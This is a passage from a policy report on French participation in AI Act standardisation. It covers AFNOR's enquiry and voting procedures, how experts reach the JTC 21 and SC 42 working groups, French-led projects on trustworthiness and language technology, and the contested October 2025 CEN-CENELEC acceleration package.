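The French procedure is also less open. AFNOR holds a public enquiry on an international draft only if the committee plans to adopt the result as a French standard. Otherwise the bureau consults only the committee's members, and outsiders have no right to comment. The lack of public comment can matter later if JTC 21 adopts the SC 42 text, although the European Enquiry would then normally include a French public enquiry. That enquiry can be limited to consulting the committee and the government if AFNOR has approved an identical French standard within the past five years.

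### What France says it wants

The AI aims in the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030*, from protecting fundamental rights to leading on sustainability, give the committee some direction on how to vote. Sustainability will be the hardest of these to pursue through votes on the AI Act standards, because none of the ten subjects in the Commission's request is about the environment. France could ask for environmental requirements in its comments, but other countries could reasonably reply that these fall outside the request. For a separate European project, France would have to find at least four other members willing to take part, since the minimum is five. SC 42 may be an easier place to start, because the Commission's request does not limit the work there.

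The strategy also claims that France has influenced the European standards agenda. Its examples are high-level bodies and coordination on the circular economy and critical raw materials. They suggest that France has useful experience in environmental standards, but they aren't evidence of influence over AI standards.

The strategy may also affect how France votes. The interministerial delegate can object to a draft on several grounds, including conflict with French standards policy, and if the objection stands, France must vote against the draft. The delegate could perhaps cite the strategy to show such a conflict, though its aims are so broad that few drafts would clearly contradict them.

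### Finding out how France voted

France's vote on prEN 18286, the draft that became the first cited standard for the AI Act, would be the natural test of all this, but the standard's publication does not show how France voted. Even if only France had opposed the draft, it would have passed easily under CEN's rules, with about 85% of the Blue-type population in favour.

CEN sends the report on a Formal Vote to its members, partner organisations, affiliates, the Commission, the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association and the committee's chair and secretary. The public doesn't receive it, so an outsider can't check whether France followed the position its committee agreed, whether it abstained because of a deadlock, or whether its votes match the national strategy. A French union might learn the result through the European Trade Union Confederation, which is a partner organisation,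 but others would have to ask AFNOR.

The Enquiry is easier to follow from outside the committee. After the meeting on the comments, the bureau must give everyone who responded to the French public enquiry the full results, including the reply to each comment and France's overall position on the draft. The recommended deadline is four weeks. Commenting is therefore the most reliable way for an outsider to learn what France decided.

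## How French experts reach the working groups and what they do there

Because the Enquiry comes late, an organisation that wants to change the wording of a draft on logging will usually achieve more by having someone in the working group that writes it. Most French organisations get someone into that group through the French AI committee, which nominates them.

### Getting a seat

If an engineer at a French start-up wants to help write the logging draft, her employer must first join the French AI committee, with her as its representative. The committee then designates her for the working group, and AFNOR, as standards bureau, registers her in the online directory that the European or international body uses. Under the *Règles pour la normalisation française*, she is expected to follow discussions in English and to argue a technical point in English, in writing and aloud.

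An expert who leaves the French AI committee also loses her place in the working group. Changing jobs could have the same effect, because she represents her employer on the committee.

As an exception, the committee can send a non-member to a single meeting if AFNOR agrees. An expert in one working group may also sit in on another group of the same technical committee when both meet in the same place at the same time, as long as the expert respects the positions France has agreed. Attending the second group regularly requires a separate nomination. If several French committees follow the same working group, as may well happen with cybersecurity, they must agree on how to choose the experts.

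Some projects have no French experts. France sends experts to the working groups for projects at priority level I, but for level II projects it sends delegates only to the full technical committee. An engineer who wants to work on a level II project would probably first have to persuade the French AI committee to raise the project's priority.

### Five roles

French participants can hold five different roles in the European and international work, and the route to each is different.

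| Role | What the person does | Who chooses the candidate in France | Who makes the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group expert | Helps to draft standards | French AI committee | AFNOR, as standards bureau |
| Delegate | Speaks for France at a meeting of the full committee | French AI committee, for one meeting | French AI committee; AFNOR notifies the secretariat |
| Project leader | Writes the first version of a standard and keeps it up to date | AFNOR, with the French AI committee's agreement | JTC 21 or SC 42 |
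| Convenor | Runs a working group | AFNOR, with the French AI committee's agreement | JTC 21 or SC 42 |
| Committee chair | Runs the full committee | The strategic committee, on a proposal that the French AI committee supports | The European or international body, under its own rules |

A project leader must already belong to the French AI committee, whereas a candidate for chair can join after the appointment.

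The French AI committee records in its minutes who is in each delegation, who heads it and what mandate it has. If there is no meeting beforehand, the secretary and the chair propose a delegation by correspondence. Non-profits can also attend through a delegation. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that SaferAI took part in JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting in November 2025 through a national delegation. SaferAI is based in Paris, so the delegation was probably French.

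### How far an expert speaks for France

Delegates must defend the French position, refrain from promoting other interests and keep disagreements within the delegation private. If someone at the meeting proposes a vote on a matter not on the agenda, the head of delegation can ask for a postponement and a consultation by correspondence.

A working group expert has much more freedom. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural rules for SC 42, national bodies individually appoint experts, who act in a personal capacity, not as official representatives of their country. The directives recommend that experts stay in close contact with the body that appointed them. CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations follow the same principle for JTC 21.

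The French rules keep this principle but add obligations. An expert must take account of the French AI committee's recommendations, seek its opinion when necessary and report back in French after each meeting. The ISO/IEC text mainly provides for experts to inform their national body, while the French rules also provide for the national body to guide its experts.

If AFNOR's committee wants companies to keep logs for a long time and a French engineer thinks a shorter period is enough, she can argue for that in the working group. She should first consider the committee's view, and she can't present her own as France's. If she then attends the JTC 21 plenary as a French delegate, perhaps in the same week, she has to defend the longer period.

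In practice, an expert's independence has limits. The French AI committee regularly confirms its list of experts, and AFNOR can reconsider the mandate of anyone who neglects their duties. An expert who keeps ignoring the committee could therefore lose her seat. A single disagreement wouldn't justify that, because the duty to "take account of" the committee is too vague.

Acting in a personal capacity doesn't make an expert independent of her employer. Under the same French rules, committee members are expected to convey the needs of whoever gave them their mandate. Her employer also pays her salary, so it probably influences what she says in the working group more than the committee does. This gives companies a good reason to send experts, but it also means the committee can't be sure that anyone will argue for the French position, even in a group with many French experts.

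Project leaders, convenors and chairs must be impartial, but project leaders may not act against the committee's position, and convenors and chairs may not initiate action against it. A French convenor could presumably guide a group to a consensus that France opposes, as long as someone else proposed the idea.

### What French participants have worked on

Patrick Bezombes held five posts in AI standards at once, according to his 2019 slides. He chaired the French AI committee, headed the French delegation to SC 42, co-convened a CEN-CENELEC focus group on AI that preceded JTC 21, chaired a French group on the governance of ethics in organisations, and was organising an SC 42 meeting planned for Versailles in April 2020. He later apparently became vice-chair of JTC 21. That would have given France a prominent post but not an extra vote, and a vice-chair presumably has the same duty of impartiality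 as a chair.

His contributions to SC 42 were mostly definitions, which can have a lasting effect because later standards reuse them. He worked on "autonomy" and "automation" in the terminology group, and on the concept of oversight in the governance group. He was also the editor and main contributor of a French draft on the governance of ethics, which France intended to propose as an international standard.

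#### Trustworthiness

The most important French-led project for the AI Act concerned the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Hub France IA cited it and a catalogue of risks as European work through which France was influencing strategic standards. The project appears to have grown into the "AI trustworthiness framework", which JTC 21 has split into two parts. Part 1 (prEN 18229-1) covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 (prEN 18229-2) covers accuracy and robustness. Together they cover five of the ten subjects in the Commission's request.

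In December 2025 JTC 21 expected to open the Enquiry on Part 1 on 23 January 2026 and on Part 2 on 11 February. By October 2026 the Commission had cited neither part. It is unclear whether a French expert still leads the work. If one does, France is in a strong position on the core of the AI Act standards, although a project leader must write what the group agrees on.

#### The risk catalogue

The catalogue would presumably list risks for providers to consider when they assess a system. JTC 21's working group on operational aspects set aside the early contributions to finish the risk management standard sooner. In late 2025 the group was still reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft of that standard.

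The group planned to restart the catalogue in 2026, but a decision by the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board may have delayed it. On 30 September 2025 the board stopped registering new projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. The freeze lasts until the working groups have dealt with the Enquiry comments on the requested standards. A catalogue that supports the risk management standard might count as linked to the request. If it doesn't, the French idea will have to wait until the freeze ends.

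#### Language technology

In a 2023 conference abstract, *CEN-CENELEC JTC 21*, Lauriane Aufrant of Inria described plans for standards on natural language processing, the branch of AI that analyses and generates text and speech. JTC 21 had decided that language technology needed its own tools, criteria and good practices, and had drawn up a roadmap with several projects. Work had already begun on an inventory defining the tasks that language-processing systems perform, and was starting on a standard for measuring their performance. The experts were also considering a taxonomy of methods, formats for annotating text, and interoperability.

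Both projects went ahead, but SC 42 now leads them. The inventory became ISO/IEC 23281 and the standard on measurement became ISO/IEC 23282. Both were open for consultation as committee drafts, an early stage, until 12 December 2025. SC 42 was also leading a joint project with JTC 21 on a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, which may have developed from the taxonomy Aufrant mentioned. The ideas on annotation formats and interoperability do not appear among the projects in ETUC's November and December newsletters.

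One advantage for France of the move to SC 42 is that an international standard on evaluating language systems could reach far more companies than a European one. But France's vote counts no more there than any other participating country's, and the text has to satisfy countries that have no interest in the AI Act.

The move also changes how a French expert can intervene. SC 42 leads a separate standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Its draft went out for a three-month ballot on 18 November 2025, and ETUC's newsletter invited JTC 21's engineering experts to work on the standard with their national bodies. A French expert with a technical objection therefore had to convince the French AI committee first.

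### Time, money and turnover

CEN-CENELEC and ISO don't pay experts for their time, so their employers usually pay them, or they work unpaid. Bezombes, who relied on EU money from StandICT to take part, called travel and accommodation costs a continual struggle. He also said people saw standards work as slow, uncertain and demanding in money and staff.

SC 42 meetings are harder to attend in person than those of JTC 21 because they are held all over the world. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend the October 2025 plenary in Sydney, so they had to rely on the meeting documents. A small French firm would probably have to do the same.

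Some public money is available. The European Commission (2025) pointed to StandICT, which funds experts in need, and to grants for recruiting experts from civil society, universities and small firms. An Inria researcher or a start-up engineer may well qualify. But these schemes support individuals for a limited time, and a standard can take years to develop.

People who have retired from a first career, such as Bezombes, a retired general, often have more time for this work than a start-up's engineers. The number of French experts close to retirement is unknown, but the committee would be wise to plan for their replacement. In the final year of a French chair's term, the secretary must arrange a renewal or a new candidate. The rules contain no such step for working group experts, so when one leaves, the committee can lose years of knowledge about why a clause reads as it does.

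Newcomers can't fill these gaps immediately. Many of the experts who joined JTC 21 were new to drafting standards, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. At the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The work requires people who understand AI systems and can also write requirements that an auditor can check. AFNOR is using EU funding to prepare training materials for current and future JTC 21 members. In late 2025, it was asking participants what obstacles they had met.

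Another problem is experts who have a seat but do no work. The secretary of the French AI committee must check that the experts registered in a working group are the ones the committee designated, and that they take part. AFNOR can withdraw the mandate of those who don't, but it is not known how strictly it does this. Inactive experts make French participation look stronger than it is, and may leave a well-supported French comment with nobody in the room to defend it. Some projects needed more help. In December 2025, more than two years after the Commission's request, the project on datasets was still asking for contributions.

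### The October 2025 package

By autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed the Commission's deadline despite earlier attempts to speed up the work. At a meeting on 14–16 October, their technical boards adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, intended to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the two main measures.

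The first concerned the six most delayed drafts. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish these texts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, the drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, so they probably included the French-led work on trustworthiness.

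The second measure removed the Formal Vote, which the ordinary rules already made optional, for any draft that passed its Enquiry. JTC 21 would publish the draft directly and leave the Enquiry comments for the next version, which it would start preparing straight after publication.

#### The objections and the reply

In a letter, the leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the usual process, as MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported on 23 October. They argued that letting handpicked experts finish the texts broke the organisations' own rules and the basic principles of standardisation.

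CEN and CENELEC replied the same day. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) quotes them calling the move exceptional and reports that they wanted to deliver the standards on time. In their own statement, they said they had consulted the European organisations for small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. They also stressed that the working groups would still see each draft and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone.

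The reply answers the complaint about openness better than the complaint about consensus. Anyone can still comment at the Enquiry, but a working group that receives a text for final comments no longer controls it. The project leaders' warning should also be taken seriously because they had practical experience with the drafts, even though some of them were defending their own role.

JTC 21's chair worked with the convenors and project leaders on a plan for carrying out the package that took the experts' concerns into account. The Commission supported the boards and said it would have each requested standard assessed before the Enquiry to check whether it could be cited. This gives the Commission early influence on the text. For example, after it reviewed the cybersecurity draft in late 2025, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

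#### What came of it

The package has produced less than the boards hoped. By October 2026 only EN 18286, the quality management standard, was finished and cited. The small drafting group contributed little to it, because the working group had unanimously agreed on the text by 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. Its Enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and publication followed just over six months later. That is long for a text that needed no changes, so JTC 21 may have resolved some comments after all. The timetable it presented in Copenhagen still included strictly limited periods for doing so.

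There is also less reason to hurry, because the main high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, which gives JTC 21 more time to settle disputes before publication.

#### What it left to national committees

The French AI committee still has a vote at the Enquiry, and a negative result would still stop a draft from going straight to publication. But the committee has lost much of its power to improve a text at that stage. If JTC 21 applies the package as announced, a French comment on the logging draft will affect only the second version, after providers have started using the first.

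This makes the period before the Enquiry more important, and during that period the committee depends on its experts. Experts in the ordinary working groups can still send final comments, so they need the committee's views before the draft arrives. The small drafting group is harder to influence because its members had to be active already, which excludes a start-up that has just joined. The French rules recommend that standards bureaux treat task groups and similar bodies like working groups. AFNOR could therefore ask any French member of the drafting group to consult the committee and report back, as other experts must.
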